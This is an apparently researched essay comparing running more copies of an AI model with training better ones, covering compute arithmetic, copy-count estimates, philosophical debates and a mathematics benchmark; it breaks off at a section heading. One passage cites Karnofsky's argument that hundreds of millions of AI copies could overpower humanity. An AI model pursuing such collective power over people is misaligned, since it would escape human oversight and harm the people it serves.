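# Running more copies versus training better models as uses of extra compute

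## Two ways to spend extra compute

AI developers use computing power, or compute, mainly to train models and to run them. A developer that has just doubled its stock of chips can run twice as many copies of its current model, train a stronger one, or do some of each. Developers face this choice often. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks trends in AI, estimates in *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) that OpenAI's computing power grew roughly fourfold in each of 2024 and 2025, doubling about every six months.

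The two uses are hard to compare because a developer trains a model once and can then run any number of copies. Epoch AI's *Train once, deploy many* notes that developers commonly train a frontier model, one of the most capable of its day, on tens of thousands of chips, while a running copy needs only a few dozen. On its simplest account, which holds prices constant, twice the copies do twice the work, and a model trained with twice the compute does more work on each chip that runs it. A developer that doubled both would then more than double its output. But twice the copies do twice the work only if there is enough useful work for them to do separately, and the gain from training depends on how much better the new model turns out to be.

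### Training and inference

A language model consists of a very long list of numbers, called weights or parameters, and a fixed recipe for combining them with a piece of text. Models process and produce text in tokens, which are words or fragments of words. The usual rule of thumb for English is three quarters of a word per token. In *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020) got 22.9 billion tokens from 16.2 billion words of web text, or about 0.7 words per token. The model computes how likely each possible next token is, given the tokens so far.

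Training sets a model's weights. In pre-training, the model predicts the next token throughout a huge body of text, and after each batch of predictions an algorithm shifts the weights slightly in the direction that would have improved them. Post-training then uses more selective material: sample answers, human preferences, and tasks such as maths problems. In reinforcement learning, the model attempts these tasks many times and the algorithm reinforces whatever worked. The weights don't change after post-training ends.

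Training compute (T) is the computation used to produce a model's weights. Inference compute (I) is the computation used for inference, which means running the finished model and doesn't change the weights. A copy is one running instance of the model, with its own stream of text or its own task. It reads a request, picks the next token, adds it to the text, and repeats.

Running a model and training one overlap somewhat, since reinforcement learning makes a model generate a great deal of text during training. GovAI's *Inference Scaling and AI Governance* distinguishes inference at deployment, which serves a request, from inference during training, where the developer has a model use more compute on a task and then trains on the results. Inference during training belongs with training compute because it leads to a new set of weights.

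Largely the same chips can train models and run copies of them. Forethought's *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025) points out that once a training run ends, the chips it used can serve a large number of copies of the model at the same time. Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, put that number at "millions" in 2024. But switching chips between the two uses is becoming harder. In *The full stack behind abundant intelligence* (2026), Sarah Friar, OpenAI's chief financial officer, writes that training and high-volume serving place different demands on chips, networks and power, and reports the first test results for a chip that OpenAI designed for inference. A developer that buys many such chips has committed part of its compute in advance to running models rather than training them.

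### Three forms of extra inference

"More inference" can mean quite different things. The plainest is more copies on different tasks: a firm that has a thousand contracts to review sets a thousand copies to work where it had one. This raises the volume of work. It does nothing for a contract that the model cannot understand, because every copy has the same weights and fails in much the same places. (Copies might also divide one large task among themselves, and whether their work then adds up is a separate matter.)

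A developer can instead have each extra copy attempt the same task. The standard measure is pass@k, which Villalobos and Atkinson (2023) define in *Trading off compute in training and inference* as the probability that at least one of k attempts is correct. If a model has a 1% chance of solving a problem on each independent try, it has about a 63% chance of solving it at least once in a hundred tries. Repeated attempts therefore let a model solve harder problems, but only if each try has some chance of success and a verifier, such as a test suite or a proof checker, can pick out the attempt that worked. For tasks without a verifier, Villalobos and Atkinson describe a second measure, n@k, in which only n of the k attempts can be submitted for checking. Under that limit, the gains from further attempts eventually stop.

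Longer reasoning within one attempt also lets a model solve harder problems. The model writes out intermediate steps before it answers and uses them to work out later steps, so it can build on partial results or correct mistakes. OpenAI's o1, announced in September 2024, made this a standard way to spend compute. A chart released with it showed accuracy on a hard mathematics contest rising with both more reinforcement learning and more inference compute per question.

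For the same compute, the user waits less time for several parallel attempts than for one long chain of reasoning. According to *Performance Foundations of Parallel & Distributed Reasoning Language Models* (2026), a model reads its whole input in one pass, but each token it writes takes another pass, which cannot begin until the previous one has finished. At 50 tokens a second, a single chain of a million tokens takes about five and a half hours. Twenty separate attempts of 50,000 tokens each use roughly the same compute but finish in about 17 minutes if they run in parallel.

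All three forms draw on the same chips, so a developer that uses more compute per task to solve harder problems can run fewer tasks at once. Forethought observes that if each task needs a hundred times as much inference, the same hardware can run only 1% as many tasks at once. Users can, however, adjust the amount for each task, putting a thousand times the normal amount into one deep problem and the normal amount into everything else. A better-trained model, by contrast, is available for every task. It can solve harder problems in a single attempt, and it can also increase the number of tasks completed if it needs fewer attempts at each, though a larger model takes more compute to run.

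### The cost in operations

Two rules of thumb put training and inference in the same unit. To process one token, a model multiplies each weight by an incoming number and adds the product to a running sum. That is two operations per weight, so a model with N weights needs about 2N operations per token. Training adds a backward pass, which works out how each weight ought to change. *CWM* (2025), a paper on a model for writing code, explains why the backward pass costs about twice as much as the forward one: it has to compute gradients (the direction and size of the useful change) for the weights and for the inputs too. Two plus four makes 6N operations per token, and a run on D tokens therefore costs

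T ≈ 6 × N × D,

while running the finished model costs

I ≈ 2 × N × (number of tokens processed).

Kaplan and colleagues arrive at the same figures. They leave out a term that grows with the length of the text being processed, because it was a small part of the total in the models they studied. Many current models use only some of their weights for each token, and for these models N counts only the active weights. Kimi K2.6, the open model that Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026) uses as its test case, has about a trillion weights and activates 32 billion per token.

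Training a model takes as much compute as running it on three times as many tokens as it was trained on. This ratio is the same for models of any size, because N cancels when the training formula is divided by the compute needed for one token of inference. As a historical check, Villalobos and Atkinson estimate that training GPT-3, from 2020, took about 3 × 10²³ operations and that a single pass takes 3 × 10¹¹, so the training run used as much compute as about a trillion passes.

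A training run on 30 trillion tokens, an assumed figure, takes as much compute as generating 90 trillion. A copy that writes 50 tokens a second continuously produces about 1.58 billion tokens in a year, so 90 trillion is a year's output for about 57,000 copies. That speed is realistic. In spot checks by Epoch AI in spring 2026, Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote 50 to 60 tokens a second and GPT-5.5 only 30 to 35. If the training run would have occupied its chips for three months, those chips could instead have run about 228,000 copies for the same three months. For a large provider, 90 trillion tokens is not much. Google recently claimed 1.2 billion tokens a second across its services, a rate that passes 90 trillion in 21 hours, though most of those tokens are probably input and nobody outside the company knows how large the models are.

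The conversion is rough, and its main errors don't all run in the same direction. It treats operations as equally easy to obtain in inference and training, but chips that generate text spend much of their time waiting for data. The chip must fetch the weights from memory again for each new token, and a provider can share that work across requests only by serving many of them together. Epoch AI calculates that a rack of 72 Nvidia chips running Kimi K2.6, with 8,000 tokens in and 1,000 out per request, must handle about 870 requests at once before arithmetic rather than memory limits its speed. When Epoch AI fitted its model to measured runs, it found that chips reached about 65% of their rated arithmetic speed and 30% of their rated memory speed. Training also falls short of the rated speeds, but usually by less than generation does.

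Reading also takes operations. If a copy reads 8,000 tokens for every 1,000 it writes, it processes nine tokens for each one written, and the number of copies falls from 57,000 to about 6,300. Epoch AI treats 25,000 tokens read per 1,000 written as typical of coding agents, which would reduce the number to about 2,200. The number of copies therefore depends heavily on the kind of work, though these figures are too low for long sessions, because a provider can store and reuse what the model has already read.

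The training formula, 6ND, covers a single run and leaves out the work that led up to it. Epoch AI estimates that most of the compute OpenAI used to develop models in 2024 went to research and experiments, a third use of chips besides training and serving, rather than to the final training runs of its released models. If that is typical, developing a new model takes more than twice the compute that 6ND suggests, and a developer that skipped the new model could run more than twice as many copies. The 57,000 figure could be wrong by a factor of ten or more for a particular workload, but it does show that one large training run and a year of running a sizeable fleet of copies take comparable amounts of compute.

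Developers spend compute on both training better models and running more copies. OpenAI split its 2025 compute roughly equally between R&D and inference, according to the same estimates, after R&D took the larger share in 2024. Anthropic spent most of its 2025 compute budget on research and training, according to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026).

### The resource loop

A company that sells AI makes this choice within a resource loop, in which it earns money from its models' capability, spends the money on compute, and uses the compute to make its models more capable. Friar (2026) describes OpenAI's business this way in *A business that scales with the value of intelligence*, and reports that its computing capacity grew from 0.2 gigawatts in 2023 to about 1.9 in 2025, while its annualised revenue grew from $2 billion to more than $20 billion. Inference brings in the money,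 since every paying customer's request needs a running copy, and training turns compute into capability. But running copies can also help improve capability, and training can also help increase revenue. Copies can work inside the company on the next model, and Friar says in *The Work Now Within Reach* (2026) that OpenAI's research organisation uses 3.1 workdays of AI agents' effort for every workday of human labour. Better models finish a customer's task in fewer attempts, which frees chips for other customers. Friar is an officer of the company, and her figures show that revenue and compute rose together, but not how much of the new compute was paid for with revenue and how much with investors' money.

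There are four views on how to divide extra compute between running copies and training. Some writers would run more copies first, because a developer with one capable model can have a very large workforce almost at once. *Counting AGIs* collects forecasts of many millions of copies, and Epoch AI's *How many digital workers could OpenAI deploy?* estimates 7 million for the tasks that models can already do. Others would train first, because better models can do tasks that were previously out of reach. Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* says that reinforcement learning opens up tasks that no amount of inference could reach before. Epoch AI's *Optimally Allocating Compute Between Inference and Training* argues for spending similar amounts on each, because one can substitute for the other at some exchange rate. Inference Magazine's *How much economic growth from AI should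 we expect, how soon?* treats experiments as the limit on AI research, so copies working as researchers would take chips from the experiments their results depend on.

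## The case for running more copies first

The case for running more copies first rests on how many there could be. Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy, estimated in his 2022 essay *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined* that whoever built the first human-level AI could use the computing power that had trained it to run several hundred million copies for about a year each. He was arguing that so many systems could overpower people without being cleverer than them, but the number also matters to a developer that wants to get work done.

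Karnofsky's figure is far above the 57,000 copies, each writing 50 tokens a second, that could run for a year on the compute of a 30-trillion-token training run. Running 300 million copies at that speed would take the compute of a training run on about 5,000 times as much text. His estimate therefore depends on a training run that uses far more compute, relative to running the finished model, than the rules of thumb give for 30 trillion tokens.

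Later estimates start from the number of chips instead. Dario Amodei's "millions" comes from his 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*, which *Counting AGIs* quotes. He expected chips to reach that number by about 2027, with each copy taking in information and acting at 10 to 100 times human speed. He called the result a "country of geniuses in a datacenter". *Counting AGIs* also quotes a smaller figure for an older model, about 300,000 copies of GPT-4 running at ten words a second each.

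*Compute Forecast* (Dean, 2025) gives a more detailed estimate as a supplement to AI 2027, a scenario in which AI systems largely take over AI research during 2027. Dean expects that by the end of that year the leading AI company will be able to run about a million copies at 50 times human thinking speed, or 500 words a second, on 6% of its compute. His quarterly table has lower figures, 600,000 copies at 430 tokens a second, which would produce only about 40% as many words. Both estimates use the scenario's assumption that the best model shrinks from 10 trillion weights to 2 trillion during 2027 while becoming much more capable. Dean limits the share to 6% because he expects the company to have plenty of AI researchers by then but too little compute for their experiments.

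### Why copies pay sooner

Copies can start work as soon as chips are free, but a better model has to be trained first. In Dean's projections, the leading company's training runs last from about four months to nearly a year, and chips used for training can't be used to serve customers in the meantime. This delay matters most to a developer that needs results soon. If a six-month run took up all of a developer's chips, the new model would have to do twice as much work per chip as the old one for the developer to break even a year after the run began, but only a third more to break even after two years.

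Running more copies is also less risky. The developer has already tested the model and knows roughly which tasks it can do, but it can't be sure how good a new model will be until it has spent the compute to train it. Forethought cites reports from late 2024 in which unnamed employees of leading AI companies described only modest gains from pre-training well beyond the size of GPT-4. Models have improved a great deal since then, but the companies had already spent the compute on those runs.

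Extra copies bring in money straight away if there is separate work for them to do. Copies lose some efficiency when they cooperate on one task, but a provider answering millions of unrelated requests doesn't have that problem. Demand also seems plentiful. In May 2026 Epoch AI estimated demand at current prices at between 200 million and 4 billion tokens a second, assuming that every software engineer who used AI daily used it as heavily as staff at Meta or Apple. It estimated that demand was growing about tenfold a year and supply only 3.4-fold, and noted that Anthropic had cut customers' quotas at peak hours. AI companies are heavy users too. According to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*, the value of OpenAI researchers' coding-agent use was recently doubling about every month.

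These figures don't show that customers want more of the same model. Demand grew while models were improving, so some of it is demand for better models, which more copies of an old model would not meet. Epoch AI's figures also combine tokens from large and small models.

The most ambitious argument for running more copies is that they could serve as a labour force. Epoch AI points out that a country can't double its population in a year, but companies can double their stock of AI chips. If AI could fully substitute for human workers, the workforce and the economy could grow many times faster than they do now. Current models are still some way from that. Epoch AI calls its count of OpenAI's digital workers speculative, and the count applies only to a narrow set of tasks.

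### What limits the number of copies

A batch is the set of conversations that share each reading of the weights. Its size depends on how fast the chips can calculate, how fast they can read from memory, and how much they can store.

Epoch AI calculates how long a rack of 72 Nvidia GB200 chips takes to read the weights of Kimi K2.6 from memory. The model has a trillion weights at half a byte each, which take up 500 gigabytes. The rack can read 576 terabytes a second, so reading all the weights once for the whole batch takes about 0.87 milliseconds.

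Each conversation also has a stored context, called the KV cache, which holds the model's computations for earlier tokens so that the model doesn't have to repeat them. For 8,500 tokens of text, the stored context takes up about 280 megabytes, and the rack reads all of it each time it adds a token to that conversation. In a larger batch, more conversations share each read of the weights, but the rack still has to read each conversation's context separately.

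Suppose that B conversations run together and that each reads 8,000 tokens and writes 1,000. Before any allowance for inefficiency, Epoch AI's formula for the rack's output is

tokens per second ≈ 1,000 × B ÷ (0.869 + 0.0005 × B)

as long as B is below about 870. One conversation on its own would get about 1,150 tokens a second. A hundred would get about 109,000 between them, and 870 would get about 667,000. Beyond that point, where arithmetic becomes the limit, extra conversations only slow the others down. Real racks produce less. Epoch AI's final figure is about 400,000 tokens a second, after it allows for measured inefficiencies and for speculative decoding, a technique in which a small model drafts several tokens and the large one checks them in a single pass.

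A provider can also choose between many slow copies and a few fast ones. Dean compares the extremes for a model with 10 trillion weights on a thousand of the inference chips he expects in 2027. If each chip holds as many conversations as its memory allows, about 440, the thousand chips run 440,000 copies at 45 tokens a second. If the provider spreads the model over groups of ten chips and gives each group only ten conversations, the chips run 1,000 copies at 1,350 tokens a second. Each copy is thirty times faster, but total output is about a fifteenth as large. The faster copies may be worthwhile when each step of the work depends on the one before, but the slow copies get far more done on separate tasks.

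### How many copies the chips can run

Epoch AI applied its model to all of the world's GB200 and GB300 chips at the end of 2025, about 3.4 million chips that provided roughly 40% of the world's AI computing power. It assumed that users would accept speeds no lower than 35 tokens a second. Dividing the chips' total output by that speed gives the number of copies.

| Tokens read per 1,000 written | Output (tokens per second) | Copies at 35 tokens per second | Copies per chip |
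|---|---|---|---|
| 8,000 | 20 billion | 571 million | 168 |
| 25,000 | 6 billion | 171 million | 50 |
| 128,000 | 500 million | 14 million | 4 |

When each copy handles sixteen times as much text, the number of copies falls by a factor of forty. The model compares each token with all the earlier ones, so the computation needed to read a text grows faster than its length, and the stored context grows too. Artificial Analysis, a company that benchmarks AI models and hardware, says coding agents run for hundreds of turns and routinely carry more than 100,000 tokens of context.

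The 14 million figure is probably too low for such agents, though, because Epoch AI assumed that the model reads the whole text afresh for every request. Tom's Hardware's *AI agents use 5x more tokens than humans as cached prompts explode* reports that text the provider has already stored accounts for more than 85% of agents' tokens on OpenRouter, a service that routes requests to many models. Reusing stored text saves arithmetic but takes up memory. On Epoch AI's figures, a conversation of 128,000 tokens needs about 4.5 gigabytes, so a GB200 rack has room for about 2,900 such conversations beside the model's weights. The table's last row works out at only about 300 copies per rack, so reuse could raise the number several times over, but not to 2,900 at the same speed, because the rack must also read a conversation's 4.5 gigabytes for each new token in it. SemiAnalysis, a research firm that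 covers the chip industry, notes that long conversations also force providers to move some stored context to slower memory.

No developer has all the chips in the table. OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI together used 20–30% of the world's AI compute in 2025, according to Epoch AI's *AI scaling*. Epoch AI also found that OpenAI's and Anthropic's compute was growing faster than the industry's. A developer that had a tenth of the chips in the table and used half of them for copies could run about 29 million copies with short contexts or 700,000 with long ones.

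Those copies would also be slower than Amodei's. Dean equates human thought with ten words a second, which makes 35 tokens a second about 2.6 times human speed. At ten times human speed, the same developer could run at most 7.5 million copies with short contexts or about 190,000 with long ones. Amodei's "millions" of copies were therefore plausible for short tasks on the hardware of late 2025, if the model was no larger than Kimi K2.6. Running that many on long tasks would have required more chips or much better reuse of stored text.

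Epoch AI's Li reports in *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* that the number of agent requests the world's chips can serve at once grew 4.6 times between the second quarters of 2025 and 2026, while the chips' peak arithmetic speed grew only 2.6 times. Epoch AI also estimates that the total memory bandwidth of the AI chips that manufacturers ship is growing 4.0 to 4.5 times a year. Training depends more on arithmetic speed than running agents does, so hardware improvements over that year probably helped running copies more than training.

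That advantage may shrink. *Совокупная мощность ИИ-чипов выросла за год в 4,6 раза* (2026), a report on the finding by the Russian technology site iXBT, attributes most of the growth to Nvidia's Blackwell generation. In Epoch AI's model, one GB300 has eight times the agentic capacity of the older H200, but the planned VR200 will have only about 2.2 times the GB300's. Epoch's estimates can also be too high. In a test with the open model Kimi K3, a GB300 achieved about half the predicted throughput.

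Estimates for the next few years are larger still. Epoch AI's *The finances of AI* estimates that memory shipped through 2027 could support 33 to 171 million frontier-model agents running at once, or billions if they used efficient open models. Li and Bye (2026), in *Hundreds of millions of AI agents are coming*, explain that the estimate starts from high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory in AI chips, because its supply limits how many chips manufacturers can make. They convert projected shipments from 2025 through 2027 into an equivalent number of GB300 chips, and then into a number of agents.

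The May estimate gives a rough check. If the 14 million long-context copies grew 3.4-fold a year for two years, there would be about 165 million at the end of 2027, close to the top of the new range. But the two estimates cover different sets of chips, and the best models are probably larger than Kimi K2.6, which would lower the number. Li and Bye also warn that slow data-centre construction could delay the chips' use. They expect that so many agents could easily work more hours than all US knowledge workers do today, but they also consider whether there would be enough work for the agents to do.

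### When each task needs more inference

The philosopher Toby Ord makes the main objection to these counts in the Forethought paper on inference scaling. He considers a future in which pre-training stalls or slows and developers make AI more capable mostly by giving it more inference on each task. If each task took a hundred times as much inference, the 14 million long-context copies would fall to the equivalent of 140,000.

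Ord's second point is that the first human-level systems might, for a while, cost more than the people who could do the same work, because each tenfold increase in inference can raise the cost of using a system by up to ten times. A developer would then have little reason to run large numbers of them. On earlier trends, he says, one might have expected these systems to cost much less than human labour, so that developers could run them at a large profit from the start and spend the profit on renting chips for more copies.

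In spring 2026, Kimi K2.6 cost $4 per million output tokens and GPT-5.5 cost $30. At 35 tokens a second, a copy writes 126,000 tokens in an hour, which cost about 50 cents with Kimi K2.6 and $3.80 with GPT-5.5. If an hour's useful work took a hundred times as many tokens, it would cost about $50 and $380 respectively, even without counting what the copies read. Many professionals charge more than $50 an hour, but almost all wages are below $380.

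The cost penalty should shrink over time. Epoch AI's *Economic impact of AI* reports that the cost of a given level of AI performance has fallen about 13-fold a year since 2023, across five benchmarks in maths, science and games of skill. At that rate, a hundredfold cost increase would disappear in about 22 months. But benchmark results may not carry over to whole jobs, and some of the fall comes from training smaller models that match older, larger ones. A developer that only ran more copies of its existing model would miss that part of the saving.

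Training a stronger model can also reduce the number of copies a developer can run. Ord calculates that when a developer scales up training in the standard way, increasing weights and data in equal proportion, ten times the training compute produces a model with about three times as many weights. Each token then takes about three times as much compute to generate, so the same chips can run about a third as many copies. Using ten times as much inference compute per task would instead cut the number of copies to a tenth.

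The loss is much smaller when only the hard tasks get extra inference. If 1% of tasks needed a hundred times the usual compute and the rest needed no more than usual, the average task would take about twice as much compute. The chips could then handle about half as many tasks, rather than a hundredth as many.

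## The case for training better models first

The case for training first is that extra copies can't supply a skill the model lacks. A developer whose copies all fail at a task would do better to use the compute to train a model that can do it. Philosophers and AI researchers were arguing about whether quantity can replace quality before today's language models existed. They mostly wrote about minds in general, so their arguments need some adapting before they apply to a developer allocating compute.

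### Speed, numbers and quality

The philosopher Nick Bostrom distinguished three forms of superintelligence in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*. A speed superintelligence can do everything a human mind can do, but much faster. A collective superintelligence is a large group of lesser minds that together far outperform any existing system in many general fields. A quality superintelligence is at least as fast as a human mind and vastly smarter.

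A developer can use the same chips to build a larger collective by running more copies, to speed up each copy by giving it more hardware, or to try for higher quality by training a stronger model. Dean's example of running a few fast copies in place of many slow ones illustrates the second use. Bostrom thought that collectives do best when a problem divides into parts that the members can solve and check separately. He doubted that adding members would help much with other problems, and asked whether an office building full of hack writers could have produced a novel as good as Proust's.

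Bostrom also argued that each form could in time produce the other two. A large enough collective, for instance, could do the research needed to design a smarter mind. He called this a system's indirect reach and held that it is the same for all three forms. Direct reach, meaning what a system can do as it stands, may differ. He suggested that it might be greatest for quality, because some problems could be impractical to solve for a system that was only fast or made up of many minds.

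A developer can conclude little from equal indirect reach, because "in time" could mean six months or fifty years. Bostrom was also writing about systems that already far outperform people, whereas copies of a weaker model might never produce a better one on their own.

### Better minds or more minds

In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (2013), Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, asked how much thinking power grows when minds become larger, faster, better designed or more numerous. He expected the largest gains from better algorithms and thought human groups gained little from extra members.

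One of Yudkowsky's examples is a 1999 chess game played over the internet between Garry Kasparov and "The World". More than 50,000 people took part, and about 5,000 voted on a typical move, with advice from five strong players. Kasparov won after four months and 62 moves. Yudkowsky thinks the team played far better than any of its members could have alone, so pooling their efforts helped, but not enough to beat one better player. He adds in a footnote that Kasparov had been reading the team's forum during the game, which weakens the evidence considerably.

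His other main example is science. The number of scientists rose enormously during the twentieth century, yet he thinks the world changed no more between 1970 and 2010 than between 1930 and 1970. He admits he knows most fields only from a distance. He blames the poor scaling mainly on human institutions, and expects AI systems could avoid much of it because they can pass skills to one another exactly.

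That concession favours running more copies only up to a point. If every member of the World team could have copied the skill of its best player, Kasparov would have faced 5,000 players of that standard, which is not the same as facing a better player. Copies of a single model already have the same skills, so the only new things they can share are what they find out while working.

Human brains are about four times as large as chimpanzees' brains, but Yudkowsky attributes most of the difference in ability to better algorithms. He considers the objection that people went to the Moon because many of them shared knowledge through language, not because any single brain is so powerful. He answers in part that chimpanzees who could transfer skills directly between their brains would probably still not understand linear algebra after a million years. On this account, sharing knowledge and individual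 ability depend on each other, and more sharing can't make up for too little ability.

Yudkowsky had made a similar point in a 2011 debate with the economist Robin Hanson. According to the *Partial Transcript of the Hanson-Yudkowsky June 2011 Debate*, he said that chimpanzees have some skills that people lack but aren't better than people at any branch of science. In *Debating Yudkowsky*, on his blog Overcoming Bias, Hanson says he thinks people pulled ahead because language let them accumulate insights through culture, while chimpanzees never had enough culture to benefit from it. He also cites research which found that most of the value of innovation comes from many small improvements by many different people.

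In a 2014 Overcoming Bias post reviewing Bostrom's book, Hanson argued that "intelligence" is just a name for being good at many mental tasks. A system that does well across a wide range of them probably needs thousands of good components, so "there's no one place to improve it". He compared this with industry. Someone in the year 1000 told that industry was coming might have imagined a blacksmith forging an industry and using it as a weapon, but industry turned out to need thousands of inventions in thousands of places.

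Hanson and Yudkowsky disagreed about whether a single AI project could suddenly overtake the rest of the world, not about whether to spend compute on training or inference. Yudkowsky's "better minds" came mainly from new algorithms rather than more computing power. Hanson expected the abilities of future systems to come mainly from their knowledge and computing resources. After reading the part of Yudkowsky's paper on this dispute, Hanson wrote in a comment on Overcoming Bias that he still hadn't seen architecture matter that much.

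Today's language models fit parts of both views. Training puts a vast amount of other people's knowledge into the weights, and Hanson expected that kind of content to matter most. But training also produces a single model that improves at many tasks at once, so developers can improve capability more or less in one place. A developer could therefore agree with Hanson about where capability comes from and still choose to train a better model before running more copies.

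### What a better model changes

Every copy can use the new weights, so the gain from a training run grows with the number of copies, but the compute it needs doesn't. Yudkowsky similarly argues that an innovation that improves all of a company's processes by 1% is a bargain at $1 million for a $1 billion company, but far too expensive for a $10 million one.

Suppose that training takes a fraction f of a developer's compute over some period, and that the new model does a fraction g more work per chip. Training then pays for itself within the period if

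g > f ÷ (1 − f).

A training run on 30 trillion tokens uses as much compute as 57,000 copies writing continuously for a year. A developer with enough compute to run 5.7 million copies would use 1% of it on this run, so the new model would have to do only about 1% more work per chip to make up for it. If experiments and failed runs raised the compute used tenfold, the new model would have to do about 11% more. This calculation leaves out the wait for the new model, during which every copy still runs on the old weights. Even so, a developer with more compute needs a smaller improvement to justify the same training run.

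A better model can also solve problems on which the old one almost never succeeds. If each attempt has a small chance p of success, it takes about 0.69 ÷ p attempts to have an even chance of at least one success. An old model that succeeded once in a million attempts would need nearly 700,000, while a better model that succeeded once in a thousand would need about 700. These figures assume that attempts are independent and that a verifier can recognize a success, so they overstate how well running more copies works if the copies tend to fail in the same places.

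On long tasks, small differences in reliability compound. Suppose a task has 100 steps and any wrong step ruins it. A model that gets each step right 99% of the time would complete the task 37% of the time (0.99^100 ≈ 0.37). A model that gets each step right 99.9% of the time would complete it 90% of the time.

The weaker model can make up this difference by repeating the whole task, if a verifier can recognise a correct result. Five attempts give it about a 90% chance of at least one success. But the number of attempts needed rises very quickly with the task's length. Over 1,000 steps, the stronger model succeeds 37% of the time, and the weaker one would need about 10,600 attempts to match it.

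Checking each step takes much less compute, because the model repeats only the steps that went wrong. The table shows the chance of completing a task when the model redoes every step that fails the check.

| Success per step | Errors the check finds | 100 steps | 1,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | none | 37% | 0.004% |
| 99% | half | 60% | 0.6% |
| 99% | nine in ten | 90% | 36% |
| 99.9% | none | 90% | 37% |
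| 99.9% | nine in ten | 99% | 90% |

A check that catches nine in ten errors therefore closes almost the whole gap between the two models, and the retries themselves use only about 1% more compute. Software tests and proof checkers can be that good. However, the check has to come before the error does lasting damage. Retrying won't reverse a payment to the wrong account, for example. The model must also be able to get the step right on a later try. If it failed because it misunderstood something, it may make the same mistake again, and if the same model does the checking, it may not notice. The stronger model can use the check too, as the last row shows.

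The table's figures are calculated, not measured on real models. Models sometimes notice and correct their own errors, so a wrong step doesn't always make the task fail. Real tasks also mix easy steps with a few hard ones, and success can depend on the hard ones.

### Tests with a fixed inference budget

The most direct evidence for training first comes from tests that give different models the same inference budget. Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) describes one that uses problems posed or popularised by the mathematician Paul Erdős. Thomas Bloom, who runs a website that catalogues these problems, chose 68 that he considered important and difficult, all unsolved in August 2026. A model must prove or disprove each statement in Lean, a programming language whose proofs a computer can check. It gets one attempt per problem, limited to $300 and 72 hours.

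A pre-release version of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved two of the 68. GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-5.5, Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Fable 5 solved none.

Astra ran with a larger budget than the rules allowed. In *FrontierMath Erdős*, Adamczewski and Bloom (2026) metered its spending at Sol's prices because OpenAI hadn't yet published Astra's. The real prices turned out to be about twice as high, and attempts that should have stopped at $300 had cost $545 to $572. They corrected for this by counting only solutions that had cost $300 or less at the real prices, which excluded a third solution that had cost $405. The correction isn't perfect, because Astra could see its remaining budget while it worked, and that figure was wrong.

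Astra solved two problems and Sol solved none, which is a small difference. If they had been equally good and had solved two problems between them, Astra would have solved both about one time in four by chance. But Astra also solved the same two problems in every later attempt, so luck is a poor explanation. The older models attempted each problem only once, so their true success rates could be well above zero.

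The result also doesn't show how much a developer gains from extra training compute. Astra may differ from the older models in algorithms, training data and post-training as well as training compute, and the test can't separate their effects. A developer that used more compute with its old training methods might gain much less.

The budget was fixed in dollars, which are only a rough guide to compute. Astra's tokens cost about twice as much as Sol's, so $300 bought about half as many, and Astra still did more with them. But prices also include OpenAI's profit, and nobody outside the company can tell from prices how many operations each model used.

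Part of Astra's advantage may come from writing Lean rather than finding proofs. When an OpenAI model settled another Erdős problem, the unit distance conjecture, its proof was 18 pages long. A later Lean version was 1.2 million lines, mainly because the standard Lean library lacked a result the proof relied on. An older model could find the right argument and still reach its spending limit while formalising it.

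### What more attempts added

Epoch AI also made further attempts with Astra, some with larger budgets and some with a different agent setup. Across all attempts, including the benchmark run, Astra solved five of the 68 problems at least once.

| Problem | Successful attempts | Cost of each success |
|---|---|---|
| 74 | 6 of 6 | $47 to $271 |
| 126 | 4 of 4 | $154 to $249 |
| 1 | 2 of 4 | $405 and $1,384 |
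| 548 | 1 of 3 | $363 |
| 571 | 1 of 3 | $617 |

Adamczewski and Bloom conclude that spending more on inference solves more problems. Extra inference raised the number of solved problems from two to five with no change to the weights, which is clear evidence that solving more problems doesn't require a better model. The additional solutions include a notable one, to Problem 1, which dates from 1931, when Erdős was 18, and is probably the oldest of his problems that was still open.

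The extra solutions were expensive, though, with all the attempts together costing more than $220,000. The benchmark run would have cost about $20,000 on the intended budget, or roughly $10,000 for each problem solved. The other $200,000 or so comes to about $67,000 for each further problem. This figure overstates the cost of a new solution because some of the money went on solving problems 74 and 126 again. The comparison also can't separate the effect of more attempts from that of larger budgets or a different setup.

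Epoch AI ran Astra 172 times on 56 of the remaining problems, two to five times on each, and every attempt failed. If Astra's average chance of success per attempt had been much above 1.7%, 172 straight failures would have been less than 5% likely. The true average could be somewhat higher, because this sample includes only problems that Astra failed to solve. The average is also a poor guide to any single problem, because a model with a one-in-three chance per attempt fails three times in a row about 30% of the time.

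Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026), the benchmark's results page, lists 17 of the 68 problems as solved by 29 October 2026, many of them in a release of more than 700 proofs by OpenAI. That is at least 12 more than Astra had solved in Epoch AI's attempts. Epoch AI gives no costs for the new proofs, so we can't tell from them whether OpenAI needed a better model or just far more inference.

Nobody gave the older models the same chance. A fairer test of copies against training would spend $220,000 on repeated attempts with GPT-5.6 Sol and see whether it solved the two problems that Astra solved for less than $300 each. Older models may sometimes be able to match Astra's results. Zvi Mowshowitz's *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems* quotes a claim that Sol and Fable both proved one of Astra's earlier results, that nonsofic groups exist. But they did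 so after OpenAI had announced the result, so whoever chose the problem already knew that an AI could solve it.

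## The case for splitting compute between the two

When an older model matches a newer one by making more attempts, its developer has used inference compute in place of training compute. A developer that knew the rate at which one replaces the other could work out which mix of running more copies and training a better model reaches a given level of performance with the least compute.

The exchange rate, c, is how many orders of magnitude less inference compute a model needs for the same performance when its training compute increases tenfold. If c is 1, a model with ten times the training compute needs a tenth of the inference compute. If c is 2, it needs a hundredth.

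### Measuring the exchange rate

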